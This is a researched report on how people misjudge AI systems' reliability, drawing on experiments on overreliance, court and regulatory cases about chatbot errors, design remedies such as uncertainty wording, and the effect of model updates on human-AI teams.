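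The model was more accurate than the people in every study. Yet people who had seen it make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. They had seen the model make mistakes, and they gave those mistakes more weight than the fact that their own were worse. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors.

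One likely reason that people rejected the forecasting tool but trusted chatbots too much is feedback. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true result after each forecast, so they could see every error. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues saw only a persuasive explanation and mostly had no knowledge of the subject. They gave the same answer as the model on 82 per cent of multiple-choice questions, and when they chose a different answer, they did slightly worse than the model. It also matters whether people have an alternative to the AI, as an admissions officer does when she can use her own judgment. The same person could therefore reject a forecasting tool after seeing its errors and still rely too much on a chatbot because its errors are hidden from her.

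Low expectations can also outlast the model that justified them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how phrases such as "just autocomplete" become folk theories, which are informal explanations that guide what people do with a technology. Many of these phrases began as narrower arguments and contain some truth. A basic model does learn by predicting the next piece of text. But a product built on it may also search the web, run other programs and check its results, so people can't judge from the phrase how well the whole system works.

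Lin finds similar thinking in publishers' rules as they stood in April 2026. SAGE, an academic publisher, and the Association for Psychological Science both wrote that such models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". They also warned that a model trained on text up to a certain date may have incomplete information. That warning still holds only for systems that cannot retrieve current documents. Lin recommends asking which tasks a particular system performs, and how reliably. He analyses the wording of policies but does not measure how many people avoid useful systems because of it.

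AI systems can improve so quickly that old impressions of them become badly wrong. *Intelligence per Watt* reports tests in which local models from 2023 succeeded on about 29 per cent of chat requests and those from 2025 on about 98 per cent. Someone who tried a local model in 2023 and gave up was right at the time, but she is unlikely to discover that she is now wrong, because she no longer uses these models and so never sees them succeed. People who trust a system too much are more likely to notice their mistake, since they keep using it and eventually run into its failures.

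## What harm follows when expectations are wrong?

A mistaken belief about an AI system does harm when someone acts on it. Two randomised trials measured this harm, one with members of the public seeking medical advice and the other with experienced programmers. Court cases, a regulator's ruling and a hospital audit give some idea of the harm outside experiments and who suffered it.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

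Language models do well on medical licensing exams, so it seems reasonable to expect people with worrying symptoms to make better decisions with a model's help. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

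The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which one. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from the doctors' list. Each group produced 600 responses.

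Working alone from the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often as these people did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of no more than about 48 per cent.

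The next table shows how often each model named a relevant condition, first when given the whole scenario and then in conversation with a participant.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the missing information, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

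Users were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

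The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The comparison with the models alone exaggerates what users lost, because a real patient never has a complete written account of the case. Better communication would not have fixed everything. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the wrong action more than 40% of the time, and people using Llama 3 did not do significantly worse at this than Llama 3 alone. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people were assigned to it at random. In that comparison, these models did not help people decide what to do and left them less able to name a likely cause.

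The participants were not ill, however, and the scenarios covered common conditions that many people recognise. The sessions took place between August and October 2024, and models have improved since. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the knowledge a model contains and what its users get from it.

The team's other tests suggest that exam scores don't show how well people will do when they use a model. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while people using it scored below 20 per cent. The team also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, but their scores on a scenario did not predict how real people would do on it. A health service that relied on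 either test would expect too much of the model.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Bean and colleagues did not ask participants beforehand how much they expected a model to help, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recorded both expectations and results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The team, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large public software projects for an average of five years.

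The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected before starting that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes, and after the study they believed it had cut it to 80. Having AI available actually lengthened the time to 119 minutes. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine learning researchers 62. The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the developers still believed in a large gain that had not occurred.

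The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they were wrong about the effect of the tool. One possible reason is that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush about the gap between belief and result, and Rush said the study did not fully explain it.

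The mistaken belief did harm because using AI was optional, and a developer who knew that the tools were slowing the work down could have stopped using them. Screen recordings show that developers used AI in about five-sixths of the cases where they were allowed to. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism about AI among five likely causes of the slowdown. The others are the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information that the developers knew but had never written down. Some developers also found it less effort to work with AI, so a few may have been content to take longer.

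The study included only sixteen developers, who reported their own working times. The raw difference between the two conditions was 34 per cent, which the researchers reduced to 19 per cent because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. They warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save time.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a programming task in many steps with little help. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI would cut a 100-minute task to 82 minutes for the returning developers (interval 62 to 109) and to 96 minutes for the new ones (interval 85 to 109). Both intervals include 100 minutes, which would mean no effect.

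METR believes the true gain is probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. To allow for this selection, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analysed the data with deliberately generous assumptions and estimated a speedup of about 20 per cent.

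The 2025 slowdown probably no longer applies to such developers using current tools, but METR calls the new data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. Developers who now report an enormous speedup, or none, may be right, but the first trial still gives little reason to trust such reports without a measurement.

Speed may also be the wrong measure, since people may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive display of research data. In a later survey, METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. But value is harder to check than time, and the answers still depend on the workers' own judgement.

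Managers can make a similar mistake about a whole company. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who found that developers produced 30 per cent more code with AI but did not complete significantly more software. The extra code had to wait for human reviewers, and the average review time rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. A manager who judged the tools by the amount of code would have expected more finished software than the company produced.

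### Invented citations in court

The source of a mistaken belief matters in disputes. A user may misunderstand a product that its maker described fairly, or believe a false description. Courts have mostly held whoever filed invented citations responsible for them.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they stood by the citations when the court and the other side challenged them, and filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose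 name appeared on a fake opinion.

The lawyers may at first have made an honest mistake about the chatbot. But the judge found that they had acted in bad faith, and he penalized them for failing to ensure their filings were accurate and for defending the citations after they had good reason to doubt them. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat someone who made the same mistake and admitted it at once.

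Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases. According to the company Vaquill, it contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal issued a decision finding, or at least implying, that a party had relied on material invented by AI. Most of this material is fake citations, but he also counts other invented arguments, and he includes some cases where nobody confirmed AI was involved. He does not try to cover every fake citation or use of AI in court, and he can't include errors that no judge noticed.

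The total grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, or about three new cases a day, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 17 May 2026 the total was 1,455, and the rate had risen to about five a day. The rate stayed at that level until October, so the increase has been fairly steady since December. However, the rate at which cases enter the database depends on how fast Charlotin and his correspondents find them, as well as on how often people file false citations.

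People without a lawyer accounted for most of the US cases in the database, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford quoted on Willison's AI weblog. Many of them can't afford a lawyer and turn to free or cheap AI tools. They are more likely than lawyers to have honestly misunderstood what a chatbot does, and they have fewer ways to check its answers.

A lawyer who buys a specialist research tool has a better reason to trust it, but may still be wrong to. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research products invented material at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, even though they retrieve real documents before answering, which is supposed to keep them accurate. *Handling Hallucinations* also describes new court rules that require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. These rules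 make the filer responsible for an error, whichever tool produced it and whatever the seller promised.

### A customer who believed an airline's chatbot

Unlike a lawyer, a customer has no professional duty to check a company's statements. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers who had already flown could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for C$1,630.36 and claimed the reduction in time, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

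Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims. He treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to prove five things:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- The customer reasonably relied on it.
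- The customer lost something as a result.

The airline mainly argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website, and the airline responsible for everything on the site.

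Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer through the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement tickets would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

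Moffatt's mistake was honest. The airline was liable because it had not taken reasonable care, and nothing in the decision suggests that it meant to deceive anyone. Sookman (2024) sees the airline's liability as a small extension of earlier law, which had dealt with automated tools that follow a fixed program.

The decision is a limited precedent. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case does not show whether a language model generated the rule or an employee wrote it into a script. The airline also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but never produced them. Another company that could prove it had a suitable term might do better.

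### Drivers and the name of a product

Tesla sells driver-assistance features that it has called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused the company of misleading buyers with these names. According to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, the DMV maintained that the cars could not drive themselves when the ads appeared, and still could not.

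As part of its defence, Tesla argued that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 (Electrek, 2026). If a regulator says nothing for years, a company might reasonably conclude that its wording is acceptable. But buyers could not have learned from the regulator's silence what the car could do, so the argument bears more on how severe the penalty should be than on whether the names were misleading.

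After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the DMV and described the name "Autopilot" as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". That finding of intent distinguishes the case from Air Canada's careless error. On the judge's view, the misunderstanding helped the seller, because a buyer who overestimated the car had more reason to buy it.

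The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December 2025 that the department accepted the finding against both names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The department dropped the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before the sales suspension took effect. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) explains that the department decided on 17 February 2026 that Tesla had done enough to keep both licences. Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and had changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. It now adds the word "supervised", as Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state*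 (2026) reports.

The regulator held the seller responsible, but the penalty was mild. The name change applies to marketing in California and comes too late for people who bought their cars under the old names. The ruling doesn't establish how many drivers the names misled. According to Raji and Dobbe, accident investigators concluded that a Tesla driver who died in 2016 had not understood Autopilot's limits, but drivers can get the wrong idea from weeks of trouble-free use as well as from a name.

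### A hospital that bought a promise

IBM sold Watson, its famous question-answering system, for use in medicine. In 2012 the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, began to use it to develop a tool called the Oncology Expert Advisor. The tool was meant to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer or leukaemia so that clinicians could "offer care advice and match patients with clinical trials", according to a university audit quoted in ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). When the hospital put the project on hold in late 2016, it had cost $62.1 million and no doctor had used the tool to treat patients.

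Accounts of the cause differ. Raji and Dobbe blame the training material, saying that privacy law kept the developers from using patient records. As a result, the tool's advice was often too general to help and did not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers. OPEN MINDS's *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* adds that nobody had updated the tool to work with the hospital's latest patient record system, so it could not use current data, however good the model was.

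Raji and Dobbe cite the university's audit as finding that the tool fell short of medicine's "gold standard". But the audit's title, as given by Becker's Hospital Review, shows that it was a review of procurement, so it is better evidence of how the hospital bought the tool than of how good the tool's medical advice was.

The audit criticized the purchase itself. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that the hospital sidestepped the university's procurement rules. According to a press account carried by MacSurfer, the project leader, Lynda Chin, set up agreements with IBM and the consultancy PwC, most of them without competitive bidding. Passages from the audit in Databahn's *MD Anderson Cancer Center Spent $62.1 Million on a failed IBM Watson* show that the project also never went through the hospital's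 usual approval process for information technology.

IBM may have promised too much, but the hospital had more power to test a promise than Moffatt or a Tesla buyer did. Competing bids would have let it compare offers, and its technology staff could have asked early what would happen when the record system changed, so the audit faulted the hospital's procedures. By the time of Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, the university was inviting proposals from new partners for AI in cancer treatment, and IBM could still apply.

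## Can design, warnings or training correct users' expectations?

Designers can change people's beliefs about an AI system in a few seconds, but more accurate beliefs do not always lead to better decisions. Some experiments on design, warnings and training measure belief, some measure reliance (whether people follow the system's answers), and some measure how often people's final decisions are right. A warning can make people more doubtful of a system and less willing to follow it without making their decisions more accurate.

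### Why lower trust is the wrong target

Suppose a student asks a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions and it gets 80 right. She can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones and accepts nine in ten of each. She ends up with 74 correct answers, because she accepts 72 right ones and rejects 2 wrong ones.

The company then adds a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. She becomes more cautious and accepts only seven in ten answers, whether they are right or wrong. The table compares this warning with a label that appears mainly on the doubtful answers.

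| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Her final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| General warning | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Label on doubtful answers | 72 | 10 | 82 |

The general warning reduces overreliance by making her accept four fewer wrong answers, but it also makes her reject 16 more right ones. If the chatbot were right only half the time, she would score 50 with or without the warning.

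The aim is therefore *appropriate reliance*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* defines as relying on an AI's advice when it helps and not relying on it when it doesn't. Anyone testing a remedy has to measure how much users rely on the AI when it is right and when it is wrong separately, or measure users' final score on the task.

### Setting expectations before use

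Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested three ways of preparing people for an email assistant that highlighted requests for meetings. People expected such a tool to be right about 75 per cent of the time, so the researchers built one that was right 50 per cent of the time. One group saw a dial showing the true accuracy, another saw example sentences with how the assistant classified each one, and a third got a slider to make the assistant detect more or fewer requests.

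In a first study of 116 people, after exclusions, each technique changed the belief it targeted. The dial lowered expected accuracy by about 12 percentage points, though people still expected too much. The examples made people feel they understood the assistant better, and the slider made them feel more in control.

In a second study, 325 people each handled 20 emails. Half got a version with eight false alarms and two missed meeting requests, and the others got one with two false alarms and eight misses. Both versions were wrong ten times, but people rated the one with more false alarms as 13 points more accurate and were more willing to use it. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that a user can ignore a wrong highlight, but after a miss has to read closely and enter the meeting by hand. In a cancer screening tool, the balance between false alarms and misses would depend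 on how serious each kind of mistake was.

Preparation raised people's average acceptance rating for the version with many misses from 4.56 to 5.23 out of 7. It did not significantly change their acceptance of the other version or of the two combined, or how accurately or quickly they handled the emails. The slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, although the assistant apparently kept its assigned pattern of errors wherever people set it. Greater acceptance may therefore have come from a false sense of control.

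### Wording that expresses doubt

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of them correct. Some of these participants saw a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" at the start of half the answers, while others saw an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers placed the phrases at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong.

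When the AI used the first-person phrases, people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often (75 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent without the phrases). Their accuracy rose from 64 to 73 per cent. The impersonal phrases had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. People with no AI scored 74 per cent, so the best wording only made up for the harm done by a poor system.

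Such phrases are less certain to help with a better system. In an exploratory analysis comparing answers with and without them, the impersonal phrases raised people's accuracy from 33 to 48 per cent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 95 to 83 per cent when the AI was right. At those rates, adding impersonal phrases at random would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. For first-person phrases, the threshold is about 74 per cent. These rough estimates may be too pessimistic, since groups that saw the phrases did no worse on the AI's right answers than people who never saw them. Still, an accurate chatbot that expressed doubt at random could easily mislead people more than it helped them.

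People respond to small differences in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent of those with "I am certain it's". Developers therefore have to match the phrase to the real chance that the answer is wrong.

More detail about uncertainty is not necessarily better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) showed 192 people medical answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

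The shading made people agree with the AI more often (73 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent with no display). This may be because it showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, which, as Kim and colleagues point out, may not be what users mean by uncertainty. For instance, a model might give "often" and "usually" similar probabilities but give a high probability to the name of the wrong drug.

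People who saw the diagram felt less sure of their own answers but checked less, clicking on a source for about 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group with no display. The diagram did not appear to make up for this by helping them spot wrong answers, since none of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard and the model's estimates of its own uncertainty too low.

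### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation can help by giving the user something to check, but people may also take the explanation itself as a reason to believe the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on both effects. One of these, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and others, 2025), found that explanations alone made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with links to sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

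Blanchard and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it any easier to judge. The title of a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) states that explanations can sometimes reduce overreliance, perhaps because some explanations do make answers easier to check. Anyone can follow a route that an AI draws through a maze and see where it crosses a wall, but a layperson can't check a paragraph of medical reasoning that way.

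Links to sources help only if people open them. Participants in the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues said they had used what they read in the linked sources for 64 to 72 per cent of questions, but the logs recorded clicks for only 31 to 35 per cent. One participant assumed the AI was right whenever a link's title matched its answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even though the sources barely supported the answer.

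### Making people think first

Designs called *cognitive forcing functions* make it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking, for example by asking users for their own answer before showing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested these designs on people making nutrition decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong, and concluded that the designs can reduce overreliance.

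*Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that the drawback of forced pauses is the effort they require from users. Users have to make that effort even when the AI is right. If each pause takes 30 seconds and one answer in 20 is wrong, users spend ten minutes pausing for every wrong answer, and they may still not notice the error. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, people who are less inclined to effortful thinking are among those most prone to overreliance, so the users who most need the pauses may also be the most likely to dislike them.

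Extra effort also does not guarantee better judgement. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in which 400 people worked on logic and estimation problems with advice from a language model. One group had to work out the model's answer from advice that only implied it, another saw a permanent disclaimer, and a third saw the uncertain words highlighted. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, meaning that people became more cautious without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

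### Disclaimers and training

The easiest remedy to add is a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes. Of the remedies Blanchard and colleagues review, such notices have the weakest and most mixed evidence. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

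For a general notice to work, the user has to suspect a particular answer, check it, find the error and then act on it. A notice that appears beside every answer helps only with the first step, and it doesn't show which answers to suspect. Most of the research cannot show which step fails, because only two of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine scepticism itself.

An organisation's brand on a chatbot may also affect what users expect. Customers can reasonably treat an airline's or a hospital's chatbot as speaking for the organisation, and the organisation may advertise it as reliable while its small print says to check everything. Blanchard and colleagues argue that such marketing can suppress the doubt a disclaimer is supposed to raise. But they found few direct studies of chatbots run by organisations, so nobody knows how large a brand's effect is.

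More specific information looks more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people where an AI tended to fail, and across three kinds of task people got better at detecting its errors and judging when to rely on it. Steyvers and colleagues, who measured the calibration gap, narrowed it by matching the wording of explanations to the model's actual confidence. Both methods help people decide which answers to doubt, as the label on doubtful answers does in the student's case. But a description of failures has to be accurate, so the developer would need to recheck it after each update.

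Training could teach the same thing, but there is little direct evidence that it works. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* proposes educational games and plain summaries of how well a model performs, but tests neither. General experience of chatbots does not seem to be enough. Everyone in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues had a degree and had used language models before, and many said they checked answers because earlier ones had been wrong. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. This participant needed a better way to check, and a course that taught people to be suspicious would not have helped.

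### Do vendors want accurate expectations?

Even a remedy that works may not reach users, because vendors can profit from high expectations. People offered less money to use a tool when Anthis and colleagues showed them more of its errors. The first-person phrases tested by Kim and colleagues made people more accurate, but also less keen to use the system again (2.91 on a 5-point scale, against 3.25 without the phrases). The impersonal phrases did not put people off, but did not significantly improve accuracy. A company that chose the more effective wording could therefore lose users to a competitor whose chatbot always sounded certain.

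One reply is that disappointed customers leave, and the email experiment gives this some support. After trying the version with many misses, people who had received no preparation were less willing to use it, by 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. The drop was 0.3 points among those who had seen the accuracy dial, although these groups were small and the difference was only weakly significant. But those users could see the assistant's mistakes, and customers will not leave over errors they never discover. In a car-shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), which Blanchard and colleagues cite, people found a search tool based on a language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

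Legal liability could protect people from hidden errors, but so far it has been a modest deterrent. The ruling on Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline less than C$1,000. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. Under it, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as the equal of a human lawyer without evidence. Such cases give vendors much more reason to avoid specific false promises than to adopt wording that makes a product more useful but less appealing.

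## Why can a more accurate model make results worse?

A new version of a model usually corrects more errors than it introduces. But users and the model together can still do worse than before if the new errors fall on cases that users no longer check and the corrections fall on cases that users already decide for themselves.

Suppose the clerks in an insurance office sort 1,000 claims with a model's help. The old model gets 800 right. The clerks have learned that it never fails on one familiar kind of claim, 700 of the 1,000, so they accept those answers unchecked. They decide the other 300 themselves and get 270 right. In total, the office gets 970 right.

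The developer then releases a version that gets 850 claims right, but only 650 of the 700 familiar claims. The clerks work as before, and the office's total falls to 920 (650 plus 270). The office is now right on 50 fewer claims, even though the model is right on 50 more. The model improved only on the 300 claims that the clerks decide alone, where it gets 200 right instead of 100.

Learning about the new errors would not fully make up the loss. If the clerks could identify the 50 familiar claims that the new version gets wrong, and decided those with their usual 90 per cent accuracy, the office would get 965 right. To beat 970, the clerks would also have to learn which other claims they could now leave to the model. With perfect knowledge of both, the office could get 985 right.

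### Negative flips and compatibility

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. Suppose the office's update caused 60 negative flips, 50 of them among the familiar claims and 10 among the rest. The 1,000 claims then divide like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 110 | 90 |

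Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases the old model got right. Compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

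- Negative flip rate, all cases = negative flips ÷ all cases = 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6 per cent
- Negative flip rate, old model's correct cases = negative flips ÷ cases the old model got right = 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5 per cent
- Compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right = 740 ÷ 800 = 92.5 per cent
- Change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) ÷ all cases = (110 − 60) ÷ 1,000 = 5 percentage points

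Compatibility and the 7.5 per cent rate add up to 100 per cent because each of the 800 cases counts towards one or the other. The choice of denominator matters most when the old model was weak. Sheng and Lu compared two versions of a small language model from the company Mistral on a difficult mathematics test. The old version solved 449 of the 5,000 problems, and the new version failed on 248 of those. That is 55 per cent of the problems the old version solved, but only about 5 per cent of the whole test.

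Neither rate shows whether users relied on the answers that flipped. If all 60 negative flips had been on claims that the clerks decide alone, the office would have lost nothing. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines two standards. An update is *locally compatible* with a user if the new model is right wherever the user trusted the old model and it was right. It is *globally compatible* if the new model is right wherever the old one was, which protects every user, whatever they believe. A developer with many customers can't track each one's beliefs, so the global standard is usually the practical one.

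### The Marvin experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested how updates affect real people. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin advised them on whether each object on an assembly line was defective. The correct labels were random, so players could not learn to do the task themselves, but they could learn when to distrust Marvin because its errors followed a rule, such as failing on blue squares.

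For each object, a player could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and lost 16 cents if wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a player who accepted every answer would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0) and had to learn when Marvin was wrong to make money.

Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For one group of players, the rule for its errors stayed the same. For another, the rule narrowed, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. A third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on some objects it used to get right.

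Players who got the compatible update did better than they would have with no update. Those who got the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when Marvin was likely to be wrong.

The payoffs made that result likely. A player who always knew when Marvin was right would have gained only about 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 objects, while accepting a single wrong answer cost 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues set a high penalty to imitate high-stakes work. Where mistakes do less harm, a more accurate but incompatible version could easily give better results.

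The harm also faded, since players' scores settled again once they had learned the new pattern. But players saw the result after every object. A nurse may find out days later, or never, that a low score was wrong, so she could go on trusting the model in the wrong cases for much longer.

### Penalising new errors

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They used real data to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die, and whether a borrower would fail to repay. For each task, they trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000.

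More data improved the models' discrimination (their ability to rank a true case above a false one) every time, but compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also got right, was only 40 to 76 per cent. It was lowest for a simple statistical model of hospital deaths. That model's discrimination score rose from 0.68 to 0.77, yet the new version got 60 per cent of the cases wrong that the old version had got right.

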